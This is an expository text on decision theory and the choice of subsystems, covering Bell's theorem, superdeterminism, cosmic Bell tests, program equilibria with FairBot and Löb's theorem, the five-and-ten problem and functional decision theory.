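Handsteiner, Friedman and colleagues (2016), in *Cosmic Bell Test*, worked with pairs of photons in a different kind of state, the *singlet*:

(|HV⟩ − |VH⟩)/√2

For the singlet to be a product, ac would have to be zero, and ad and bc would both have to be nonzero. But if ac is zero, then either a is zero, which makes ad zero, or c is zero, which makes bc zero. No choice of numbers works, so neither photon has a definite state of its own, although the pair does. Physicists call such photons *entangled*.

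Each photon still has a *reduced state*, which gives the probabilities for every measurement on that photon alone. For the singlet, it is

ρ = ½|H⟩⟨H| + ½|V⟩⟨V|

which stands for equal chances of horizontal and vertical. Suppose Alice has one photon and puts a filter in front of it at an angle θ to the horizontal. A horizontal photon passes with probability cos²θ and a vertical one with probability sin²θ. Her photon therefore passes with probability ½cos²θ + ½sin²θ = ½, whatever angle she chooses.

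Now suppose Bob, far away, measures the other photon first. In the singlet, his measurement leaves Alice's photon polarised at right angles to his result. If he measures horizontal against vertical, her photon is equally likely to end up vertical or horizontal, so it passes her filter with probability ½, as before. If he measures at 45° against 135° instead, it passes with probability ½cos²(θ − 45°) + ½sin²(θ − 45°), which is also ½. Bob's choice doesn't change the frequencies Alice sees, so he can't use it to send her a message. This result, called *no signalling*, holds for every joint state and for anything Bob can do to his own photon.

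So a subsystem's state can be enough for local predictions even when the state of the whole does not split into parts. Alice can use ρ as her s without knowing what Bob is doing or whether he exists. But the reduced states leave out how the photons are related. Two unrelated photons with random polarisations have the same reduced states as the singlet, yet when both are measured along the same direction, the unrelated photons give matching results half the time and the singlet photons never do. A chooser can therefore ignore Bob's photon if the payment depends only on Alice's result, but not if it depends on whether the two results match.

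Alice's prediction would also improve if she learned Bob's result. If he finds H, her photon is certain to be vertical. In standard quantum mechanics, she could not have learned this beforehand from any measurement on her side.

### Hidden facts and the number 2

A natural explanation is that the photons carried matching instructions from the start. John Bell showed in 1964 that no explanation of this kind can reproduce all the quantum predictions, given some plausible assumptions. Write λ for whatever hidden facts help to determine the results. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) separates the assumptions as follows:

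1. *Parameter independence*: given λ, the result at one end does not depend on which measurement the other experimenter makes.
2. *Outcome independence*: given λ and both settings, the result at one end adds nothing to a prediction of the other.
3. *Measurement independence*: the settings are statistically unrelated to λ, so P(λ | x, y) = P(λ) for settings x and y.

In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt (CHSH) derived a version that experimenters could test. Alice chooses between two settings, and so does Bob. Suppose a pair of photons carries a fixed result for each, A or A′ for Alice and B or B′ for Bob, all equal to +1 or −1. Then

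A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′) = ±2

because one bracket is always 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Writing E for the average product of two results, we get

S = |E(A, B) + E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) − E(A′, B′)| ≤ 2

Adding chance at each end doesn't help, because such a model amounts to an average over fixed instructions.

For the singlet, two measurements at an angle δ to each other give opposite results with probability cos²δ. Alice chooses between 0° and 45°, and Bob between 22.5° and −22.5°. In three of the four combinations, their angles differ by 22.5°, so the results are opposite about 85% of the time and the average product is −0.707. In the fourth, the angles differ by 67.5°, so the results agree about 85% of the time and the average product is +0.707. This gives S = 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.828.

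Experiments have repeatedly found values above 2. Earlier ones left *loopholes*, ways a local hidden mechanism could still have produced the data. A signal might have had time to pass between the two ends, or the detectors might have caught an unrepresentative sample of the photons. *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (2015) reports a violation with both loopholes closed.

Parameter and outcome independence together amount to the proposal's screening-off assumption, with λ included in Alice's boundary. So if measurement independence holds, no choice of boundary variables can screen her photon off from Bob's end. In standard quantum mechanics, λ is just the singlet state and outcome independence fails. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, which gives every particle a definite position, parameter independence fails, but nobody knows the positions precisely enough to use this to send signals.

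Some philosophers think there is no conflict with relativity if relativity forbids only faster-than-light signals. *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (Ahmed and Caulton 2014) notes that Bell found this unsatisfactory. Talk of what "we" can signal, he wrote, "immediately provokes the question: Who do we think we are?" He wondered whether "we" includes plants or pocket calculators. The no-signalling result is exact, but Bell objected that calling something a signal requires an agent who can set one variable freely, which is the assumption the proposal makes about the act.

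### When the settings share a past with the photons

Each pair of photons undergoes only one of the four combinations of measurements. The limit of 2 therefore follows only if the pairs measured in each combination are a fair sample, which measurement independence guarantees. Measurement independence is the probabilistic version of independence of the act, applied to λ and both experimenters' choices.

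*Superdeterminism* rejects measurement independence to keep the other two assumptions. It usually holds that something in the past affected both the photons and whatever chose the settings. A superdeterminist can still accept the causal version of measurement independence, which says that λ would stay the same if someone reached in from outside the world and changed a setting. But no actual experiment uses a setting chosen from outside the world.

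Determinism alone does not have this consequence. If a computer chose the settings from the digits of π, which are fixed, we would still expect the settings to be unrelated to the photons. Superdeterminism adds the claim that the settings and the photons are related in the way needed to produce the quantum results.

The attraction of giving up measurement independence is that no influence has to travel faster than light. Hance and Hossenfelder conclude that if nature is local, measurement independence must fail. *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* (2024) sets out to answer them. Handsteiner and colleagues cite models in which a modest correlation between the settings and the hidden causes is enough to reproduce the quantum results.

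Critics reply that the past would have to be *fine-tuned*. Experimenters can use starlight, lottery numbers or a whim to choose settings, and each source would need the right correlation with the photons. *Clarifications on the Experimental Status of Real Quantum Theory* (2026) treats fine-tuning as a characteristic of superdeterminism. But according to *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025), a theory can reject measurement independence without being deterministic or relying on unusual initial conditions, and defining superdeterminism by those features excludes such theories in advance.

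A second objection is that superdeterminism could undermine science in general. If coin tosses could match the state of whatever we test without our knowing, a drug trial might give the real drug only to patients who were about to recover anyway. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) describes this as the usual reason for excluding superdeterminism, since experiments cannot rule it out. The objection is a good reason not to accept superdeterminism without further detail, but it would not apply to a theory that predicted the correlation for entangled photons and no such correlation for patients.

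By a theorem of Bell, Kochen and Specker, we can't in general explain quantum statistics by assuming that every quantity already has an ordinary, definite value. *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* therefore argues that quantum mechanics is in tension with the determinism that superdeterminists usually want.

### Settings from stars and quasars

Experimenters can't eliminate common causes, but they can restrict when those causes acted. Handsteiner and colleagues set up three stations on buildings in Vienna, with a telescope at each end pointed at a different star. While the entangled photons were in flight, the colour of the starlight selected the settings. Red light triggered one measurement and blue light the other. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues repeated the experiment on the island of La Palma, using quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, instead of stars (*Cosmic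 Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, 2018).

| Source of settings | Date | S | Latest time for a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, first run | 21 April 2016 | 2.43 | about 600 years ago |
| Stars, second run | 22 April 2016 | 2.50 | about 580 years ago |
| Quasars, first pair | 11 January 2018 | 2.65 | 7.78 billion years ago |
| Quasars, second pair | 11 January 2018 | 2.63 | 3.22 billion years ago |

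A common cause must have affected the light from at least one of the sources before that light was emitted. For the first pair of quasars, this rules out 96.0% of the space-time volume of the experiment's past light cone as a possible location for the cause, and for the second pair it rules out 63.5%. The test with stars had ruled out only about a hundred-thousandth of one per cent.

Some settings came from stray light instead of the quasars. Rauch and colleagues allowed for the worst case, in which a hidden mechanism uses every such setting to reach S = 4, the largest value arithmetic permits. If the shares of these settings at the two ends add up to ε, the mechanism can raise S to 2(1 − ε) + 4ε, so ε would have to be 32.5% to produce 2.65. Given the measured amount of stray light, the probability that such a mechanism would produce so strong a violation in the first test was at most 7.4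 × 10⁻²¹.

Both experiments assumed that the detected photons were a fair sample, and that nothing along the light's path had changed its colour or revealed it in advance. Another 2018 test, *Testing Local Realism into the Past without Detection and Locality Loopholes*, did not need the fair-sampling assumption for its entangled photons, but its starlight traced the settings back only 11 years.

None of this excludes a common cause older than the quasars' light. The past light cones of the first two quasars overlapped until 13.15 billion years ago, less than 650 million years after the big bang. Rauch and colleagues suggest using the cosmic microwave background, which is older than any quasar. Even then, a superdeterminist can accept every such result by tracing the correlation to the beginning of the universe.

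### Bets on the correlations

If superdeterminism were true, choosing a setting would be like choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the choice would be evidence about λ without affecting it. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, noticed that CDT and local hidden-variable models use matching formulas. CDT averages over the facts outside the chooser's influence with probabilities that don't depend on the act, and a local hidden-variable model averages over λ with probabilities that don't depend on the settings. The physicist adopts this formula because he thinks the settings and λ are uncorrelated, whereas a causal theorist uses it even when she believes her act is correlated with the facts she can't influence.

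Cavalcanti turns this into a game show. Alice has a row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button, and Charlie has matching boxes on the other side of the world. Pressing a button releases a marble marked +1 or −1. Alice can take a thousand dollars and not play, or she can play and win a million if S (without the absolute-value bars) exceeds 2.8. The host explains that a mechanism inside the boxes predicted which buttons both players would press and printed the numbers on the marbles accordingly, and Alice knows that almost everyone who plays wins. But as Cavalcanti applies CDT, the probabilities of the marbles are the same for every combination of buttons, so Alice expects S to be at most 2 and takes the thousand.

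Ahmed and Caulton think this calculation is mistaken. Charlie's choice of button is not Alice's act, so she should treat it as part of the world and as evidence about the marbles. Suppose that whenever Charlie is going to press red, both of Alice's marbles match his red one, and whenever he is going to press green, her red marble matches his green one and her green marble is the opposite of it. The value is then 4, although nothing depends on what Alice presses. Whether CDT advises her to play can therefore depend on whose choices count as inputs in the model.

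Ahmed and Caulton's own bets involve only one decision-maker. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper describe the equipment as two receivers, each with settings 1, 2 and 3. Each receiver displays "yes" and "no" equally often. The receivers always agree when they are on the same setting and agree 25% of the time when they are on different settings.

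In Schwarz's version of the bets, in *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, the chooser first picks two different settings (1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3). She then bets on "same", which pays $2 if the receivers agree, or on "different", which pays $1 if they disagree. Given the 25% chance of agreement, "same" is worth $0.50 and "different" is worth $0.75, so EDT recommends "different".

Suppose that each pair of particles carries a list of answers, such as yes for setting 1, yes for 2 and no for 3. With three settings and only two answers, every list gives the same answer for at least two settings. If the probabilities of the lists don't vary with the chooser's act, the probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of settings must add up to at least 1. If M is the highest of these and m the lowest, then 2M + m ≥ 1, so 2M ≥ 1 − m. The best bet on "same" is worth 2M and the best bet on "different"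 is worth 1 − m, so CDT never ranks "different" above the best bet on "same". Raising the prize for "same" to 2.10 dollars would break any tie in its favour, but that bet would still be worth only 0.525 dollars at the observed frequency.

Ahmed and Caulton claim that CDT and EDT disagree on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment:

- **A2**: the particles carry lists, and the lists are correlated with the settings without the settings affecting them.
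- **B2**: outcome independence fails, but no causal connection links the two readings.
- **C2**: parameter independence fails, again without a causal connection.

B2 and C2 involve no lists, but Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal theorist must treat the chances of causally separate readings as independent. Let x and y be the chances of "yes" at the two ends when both have the same setting. Since the receivers are certain to agree, xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1, which is possible only if x and y are both 0 or both 1. The chances then fix every answer, just as a list would. The argument extends to anyone who gives one of these hypotheses any positive probability, though Ahmed and Caulton concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation leads to the conflict.

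Schwarz objects that a causal theorist has no reason to accept such chances, because Bell refuted the assumptions behind them. Suppose the experiment is over, both receivers were on setting 3, and someone offers you a bet that they agreed. Your bet doesn't influence the readings, but that doesn't make the chance of agreement one half. If CDT uses the chances from quantum mechanics, it recommends "different", as EDT does.

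Koberinski and colleagues agree, and add that the argument about B2 assumes outcome independence, which B2 contradicts, and that the argument about C2 makes the same mistake with parameter independence. They think CDT should take account of any lawlike dependence, causal or not. Ahmed and Caulton had tried to avoid the clash with Bell by letting the chances vary from one run to the next, so that they need not match the long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues reply that if the chances in every run satisfy Bell's inequality, so does their average. The frequencies can then violate the inequality only if the settings are correlated with the variation in the chances.

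These replies succeed against the bets on B2 and C2. They are less successful against the bet on A2, which is itself the hypothesis that the correlation exists. Lists of three answers plainly exist, although Koberinski and colleagues say that the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem rules them out. That theorem is about larger sets of measurements. If the lists vary with the settings, they can also agree 25% of the time on every pair of different settings. A causal theorist who accepts A2 faces a Newcomb problem, and her answer will depend on what she thinks one should do in Newcomb's original problem. Ahmed and Caulton favour taking one box. Someone who rejects superdeterminism can disregard A2 in practice, although even a small probability for it would matter if two bets were otherwise almost equally good.

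### Where to divide a quantum world

So far the two photons have served as the parts. The mathematics of the joint state allows other divisions. Consider four entangled states:

(|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2, (|HH⟩ − |VV⟩)/√2, (|HV⟩ + |VH⟩)/√2, (|HV⟩ − |VH⟩)/√2

We can label each of the four Bell states of a photon pair by whether the polarisations are the same or different, and by whether the sign is plus or minus. These labels, kind and sign, behave mathematically like a pair of qubits. In this division the singlet is |different⟩|minus⟩, a product state with no entanglement. But if one photon is polarised at 45° and the other is horizontal, each photon has its own state while kind and sign are entangled. So whether a state is entangled depends on the division, and the state alone doesn't determine which division to use.

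The way the state changes gives a reason to prefer one division. Suppose the only force between the photons depends on whether their polarisations are the same or different. This force generally entangles the photons. In the division into kind and sign, it acts only on the kind, so each part develops independently. Someone living in a world with only this force would do better to model kinds and signs than photons. In our world, however, detectors interact with photons one at a time and in one place, so an observer on a roof in Vienna cannot measure the sign without a partner on another roof.

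*Decoherence* occurs when contact with the surroundings makes parts of a quantum system look classical. Suppose a dust grain is in a superposition of two places, and air molecules bounce off it differently depending on where it is. The grain becomes entangled with the air. The terms in the grain's reduced state that distinguish a superposition from ordinary uncertainty are proportional to the overlap between the two resulting states of the air. If each collision multiplies that overlap by 0.9, then after 100 collisions it is about 0.00003. In every measurement on the grain alone, the grain then behaves as if it were in one place or the other.

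This explains why position is a useful variable for dust, but it already assumes a division into grain and air. *Quantum mereology* (mereology is the study of parts and wholes) tries to find the division too. In 2020, the physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh proposed starting with only the quantum state space and the law that governs it, then comparing possible divisions. In a good division, the parts become entangled slowly, and some quantities stay sharply defined for a long time and so follow roughly classical paths. This is similar to Simon and Ando's search for parts that interact weakly, but it doesn't start with a list of components.

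So, under the proposal, a modeller who wants a simple f can't divide the world however she likes. But the method needs the law for the whole system, which no chooser has in usable form. It can also rank several divisions about equally, and it doesn't determine which part is the chooser.

### A subsystem that can deliberate

Under the proposal, the chooser computes f once for each act, with the same s each time, so she must use her description of s more than once. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that a purely quantum system can't do this. By "purely quantum" they mean without decoherence, so that no particular set of states, or *basis*, is favoured. They require an agent to build a model of its world, use it to evaluate the consequences of different acts, and reliably perform the best one.

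The *no-cloning theorem* causes the first difficulty. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so given a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ the machine must produce

a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

Two copies of the original would be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which also contains the terms ab|0⟩|1⟩ and ab|1⟩|0⟩. The two results are the same only if a or b is zero. A machine can therefore copy states from a known basis, but not an arbitrary unknown state. The agent could move a state from its surroundings into its memory, but the state would then no longer be in the surroundings for the agent to act on. The state in memory would be enough to test only one act, because reversing the test to try another would erase the first result.

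An unknown qubit can be copied imperfectly. The best machine that works for any qubit produces two copies, each matching the original with a fidelity of 5/6. Adlam and colleagues judge that approximate methods are not accurate or general enough for reliable choice.

Suppose the surroundings contain as many identical copies as the agent wants. The agent can test two acts, each on its own copy, but must then perform the better act on a third. A quantum process could perform the first act when the results are "success, failure" and the second when they are "failure, success". But the tests usually end in superpositions. Because quantum processes are linear, the process then performs a mixture of both acts and generally leaves the third copy entangled with the tests. Adlam and colleagues prove that no quantum process always selects the better act.

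The argument uses a demanding definition of agency, under which an agent must compare options. A thermostat only follows a fixed rule, so the theorem doesn't rule out a quantum system that does something similar. A quantum computer can also copy inputs that it receives in a known basis, but Adlam and colleagues say this depends partly on the classical equipment that prepares those inputs. They also allow for agents in a universe that follows quantum laws everywhere, as in the many-worlds interpretation, where decoherence has made some states stable enough to copy.

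If the argument is right, an agent's subsystem must include a memory whose states survive copying and a process that compares the results and acts on them. The subsystem must also be large enough to produce decoherence internally or open to surroundings that produce it. Isolating a small quantum system better makes its future easier to calculate from its own state, but removes the decoherence that a chooser inside it would need. The model can represent the effect of air molecules hitting the chooser's brain as a fixed set of stable brain states with some noise, without tracking every molecule, much as the program for dyes represents water by one constant.

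## Programs that read each other's code: dependence without distance

Anyone can copy a program from a classical memory and give it to someone else, who can try to work out what it will do. This allows a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player writes a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

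A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, showed that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. His program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, but two CliqueBots defect against each other if even one variable name differs. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

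### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use proofs instead of simulations. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

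When FairBot plays another FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, from 1955, determines which one occurs. The theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "PA proves φ", then PA proves φ.

According to Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it also proves. We might have expected it to prove this for every φ, since we believe that whatever PA proves is true. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that if φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is.

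The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct L so that PA proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Suppose PA also proves □φ → φ.

1. If L has a proof, then PA also proves □L. Together, L and □L give φ, so φ has a proof too. This reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves □L → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, PA proves □L → φ.
3. L is equivalent to □L → φ, so PA proves L.
4. Since L has a proof, PA proves □L, and by step 2 it proves φ.

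Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". Their code guarantees that □A → B and □B → A.

1. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and B has a proof.
2. If both have proofs, both FairBots cooperate, so A and B are true.
3. PA therefore proves □(A & B) → (A & B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A & B.

Both searches succeed, and each FairBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The two programs can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems if those systems have enough in common.

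DefectBot returns D whatever code it receives. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and gets 1 instead of 0. Löb's theorem can't produce cooperation here because the argument would need PA to prove □A → B, where B is now the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". Proving this would mean proving that A has no proof, and a consistent PA can't prove that any sentence lacks a proof.

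FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always returns C, although defecting would give FairBot a higher payoff. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The stronger system adds the axiom that PA is consistent, which PrudentBot needs in order to establish that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The table shows the payoff to each program on the left.

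| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Two programs that each cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects will defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The proof is the argument above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects".

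Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers FairBots that check only proofs up to length k. If k is too small, both defect. A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate once k is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified the theory of such programs with Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

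A causal theorist can submit FairBot, because the opponent receives the code and so her choice of program causally affects what the opponent does. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it, and two FairBots are therefore an equilibrium.

After the programs exchange code, they could run in different galaxies with no signal between them, and their acts would still match. If a cosmic ray changed one FairBot's output to D at the last moment, the other would still cooperate, and the faulty one would get 5. Setting a program's act therefore gives a different result from changing its code, even though the code normally determines the act.

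### A world that never mentions the agent

FairBot knows which program it is playing against. An agent may instead face a world in which it has to find out where its own decision matters. Slepnev modeled Newcomb's problem as a program with no inputs:

world = M(agent) + T(agent)

The agent outputs 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. M is the amount in the opaque box, so M(1) = 1,000,000 and M(2) = 0. T is the money the agent gets from the transparent box, so T(1) = 0 and T(2) = 1,000. Pasting the agent's code into this program gives a single calculation with a single result, like the global prediction that includes the predictor's own act.

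Vladimir Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes one term:

world2 = M(agent2) + T(agent)

The predictor uses agent2, which has the same output as the agent but may otherwise look nothing like it. An agent that searched world2 for its own code would find it only in the second term. It would conclude that outputting 2 adds 1,000 and changes nothing else, so it would take both boxes and get 1,000. We could replace the remaining mention of the agent with a third equivalent program. The world would then contain none of the agent's code, but its result would still match the agent's decision.

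Nesov's agent looks for proofs about its output instead of copies of its code. It outputs 1 if it proves that

agent = 1 → world2 = 1,000,000, and agent = 2 → world2 = 1,000.

To prove this, it must show that agent and agent2 have the same output. Nesov concludes that the agent should work out what depends on its decision instead of accepting a list that comes with the problem. This challenges the proposal's formula s′ = f(s, b, a), which marks only one place where the act enters. If b contains a hidden copy of the agent, varying a alone gives the wrong comparison by Nesov's standards.

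An agent has no general method for finding every such copy. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, suppose a procedure could always decide whether a program has the same output as our agent. Take any program q, and write a new program that runs q, ignores the result and then runs the agent's code. The new program has the agent's output if q eventually stops, and no output if q runs for ever. We could then use the procedure to decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved no general method can do.

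The theorem doesn't prevent an agent from recognising particular copies, since many equivalences have short proofs. If every program in the world stops within a known time, the agent could in principle run them all. In a finite physical world, the practical obstacle may therefore be the amount of computation that checking requires, rather than undecidability.

Having the same output is also too weak a test for a copy. The program "return 1" has the same output as an agent that takes one box, but its output doesn't depend on the reasons for taking one box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes a similar distinction with calculators. Two working calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because both are adding. If both are also pink, that may be a coincidence. A better test is whether the program gives the same answer as the agent on every problem they could face.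 Rice's theorem applies to this test too, and running the programs can't confirm a match if there are infinitely many problems.

In Newcomb's problem, an earlier state of the chooser linked her act to the prediction. The calculators' outputs can match without any such link. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, after humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently. A decision procedure could also be discovered independently in two places. A copy of the agent might be too far away for light to have travelled between them, while the table next to the agent computes nothing. A modeler therefore can't rely on any spatial boundary to contain everything whose behavior matches the agent's output.

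### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning about code can reveal hidden copies, but it can also mislead an agent about its own options. In the version of the five-and-ten problem that Demski and Garrabrant analyze, the universe pays whatever the agent takes, so U = A. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

A = 5 → U = x, and A = 10 → U = y

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Now let P be the sentence

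A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0.

The second half looks false, but an agent with enough time can prove it:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
2. The agent then finds a proof that five dollars is better, so it takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "A = 10" is false. In standard logic a conditional with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
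5. PA can derive all this from the code, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

This argument has the same structure as the one for FairBot. In both, finding a proof of a sentence leads the program to do what makes the sentence true. FairBot cooperates as a result, while the program here loses five dollars.

As with the box that defies predictions, a smaller model wouldn't help, because this universe contains only the agent and its payment. But a more complicated universe can make things worse. Suppose the agent searches for proofs about which option pays more, starting with short ones, and acts on the first it finds. In the simple universe, it finds the genuine proof first and takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant point out that rewriting the universe to make its payments harder to work out lengthens the genuine proof but hardly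 changes the length of the spurious one.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this universe can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that universe. Or suppose a robot always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it also imagines the damage and so expects a bad outcome, which is a poor reason to avoid the path on the right.

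The agent could instead occasionally try each act at random, at times it can't predict, and learn over many similar problems what usually follows from each. But these trials measure the effect of an unexpected act, which may differ from the effect of being an agent that chooses it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The candidate might gain from a random theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but it wouldn't be hired if it had a settled policy of stealing.

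One reader of Nesov's post suggested a *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately performs any act it proves it won't perform. In the five-and-ten problem, P and U = A together entail that the agent doesn't take the ten, because taking it would have to pay both 0 and 10. A proof of P would therefore lead to a proof that A is not 10, the rule would make the agent take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only truths, P has no proof short enough for the agent to find. For this to work, the rule has to search slightly longer proofs than the rest of the program, and search them first. Like the box that flashes the colour nobody typed, the agent acts against predictions, but only its own. It can't find a proof that an option is impossible, but it may still fail to find out what the option would lead to.

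The subsystem proposal gives a simpler answer by replacing A with an input a, so that U(a) = a and ten dollars is better than five. Demski and Garrabrant remark that if we can imagine putting different agents into the same universe, we have already cut an agent-shaped hole in it, which is most of the difficulty. This is easy when the universe mentions the agent once by name. In world2, agent2 also has to be removed, and the agent can find it only by reasoning about code. Treating the act as an input therefore avoids the spurious proof but can miss copies of the agent. Reasoning from the complete code can find those copies, but it also allows spurious proofs.

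### Setting the output of a computation

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to treat the decision as an input without missing the copies. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that a chooser think of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results. When she considers an output, she changes everything that depends on it, including the acts of her copies and the predictions of anyone with an accurate model of her. Everything else stays the same. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the value of an act as

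FDT(a) = Σ P(s ‖ δ recommends a) · V(a, s)

where δ is the chooser's decision function, V is the value of doing a in state s, and P(s ‖ X) is the probability that s would hold if X did. CDT has the same form, with "the chooser does a" in place of "δ recommends a".

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of δ, so FDT gives the two choices the same values as EDT and recommends taking one box. The parasite that makes people fond of cats has no such model, so FDT uses the same probability of infection for both choices and makes the same recommendation as CDT about petting the kitten.

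FDT differs from CDT and EDT in a case due to Parfit. Someone is dying in the desert, and a driver will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. He is right 99% of the time, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. After the rescue, CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. FDT recommends paying, because if her decision function recommended keeping the money, the driver would probably have left her behind. On average, people who would pay lose $10,990, compared with $990,000 for people who wouldn't.

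Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, rejects several of these recommendations. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse to pay because people who refuse are blackmailed less often. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

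He also has a more basic objection, to the supposition itself. If δ recommends one box, then "δ recommends both boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337". A conditional that starts from an impossibility is a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT needs counterpossibles, and that its main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of them.

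Schwarz explains that when mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if δ recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars. The chooser also presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. She would then be certain of some premises and certain that one of their consequences was false, which the probability calculus doesn't allow.

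Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, though it may be necessarily true. A chooser also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mainly about how predictors would respond if her function had a different output, and people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed the theory, accepts that it isn't clear how to formalise such reasoning.

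The comparison with mathematicians helps while the chooser doesn't yet know what δ recommends, because she can then give each answer a positive probability. But with ordinary conditioning she would learn only what each answer is evidence of, which is EDT applied to mathematical facts. If she uses proofs instead, she may reach absurd conclusions about the answer δ doesn't give, as the five-and-ten problem shows. The reply makes it plausible that a good method exists, but FDT's formula has no definite value until someone supplies that method.

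Kocurek argues that most choosers don't need counterpossibles. The phrase "my decision function" can refer to whichever function I use, just as "the winner" refers to whoever wins. I could have used a different function, so my function could have recommended both boxes, even if δ never could. A chooser needs a counterpossible only if she is certain which function she uses and remains certain while supposing that it gives a different output. Few people are in that position, but a program with access to its own source code might be.

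Kocurek's reading still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because if I had used a different function, a predictor who examined me would have found that one. But the reading doesn't seem to make the choices of independent copies depend on mine, since aliens who discovered δ by themselves would still be using δ if I had used another function. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant, in which the chooser imagines replacing her decision function. They argue that to keep the predictions matched to her choice, she would have to imagine every predictor of the original function behaving as if that function had changed, which brings back the impossible supposition.

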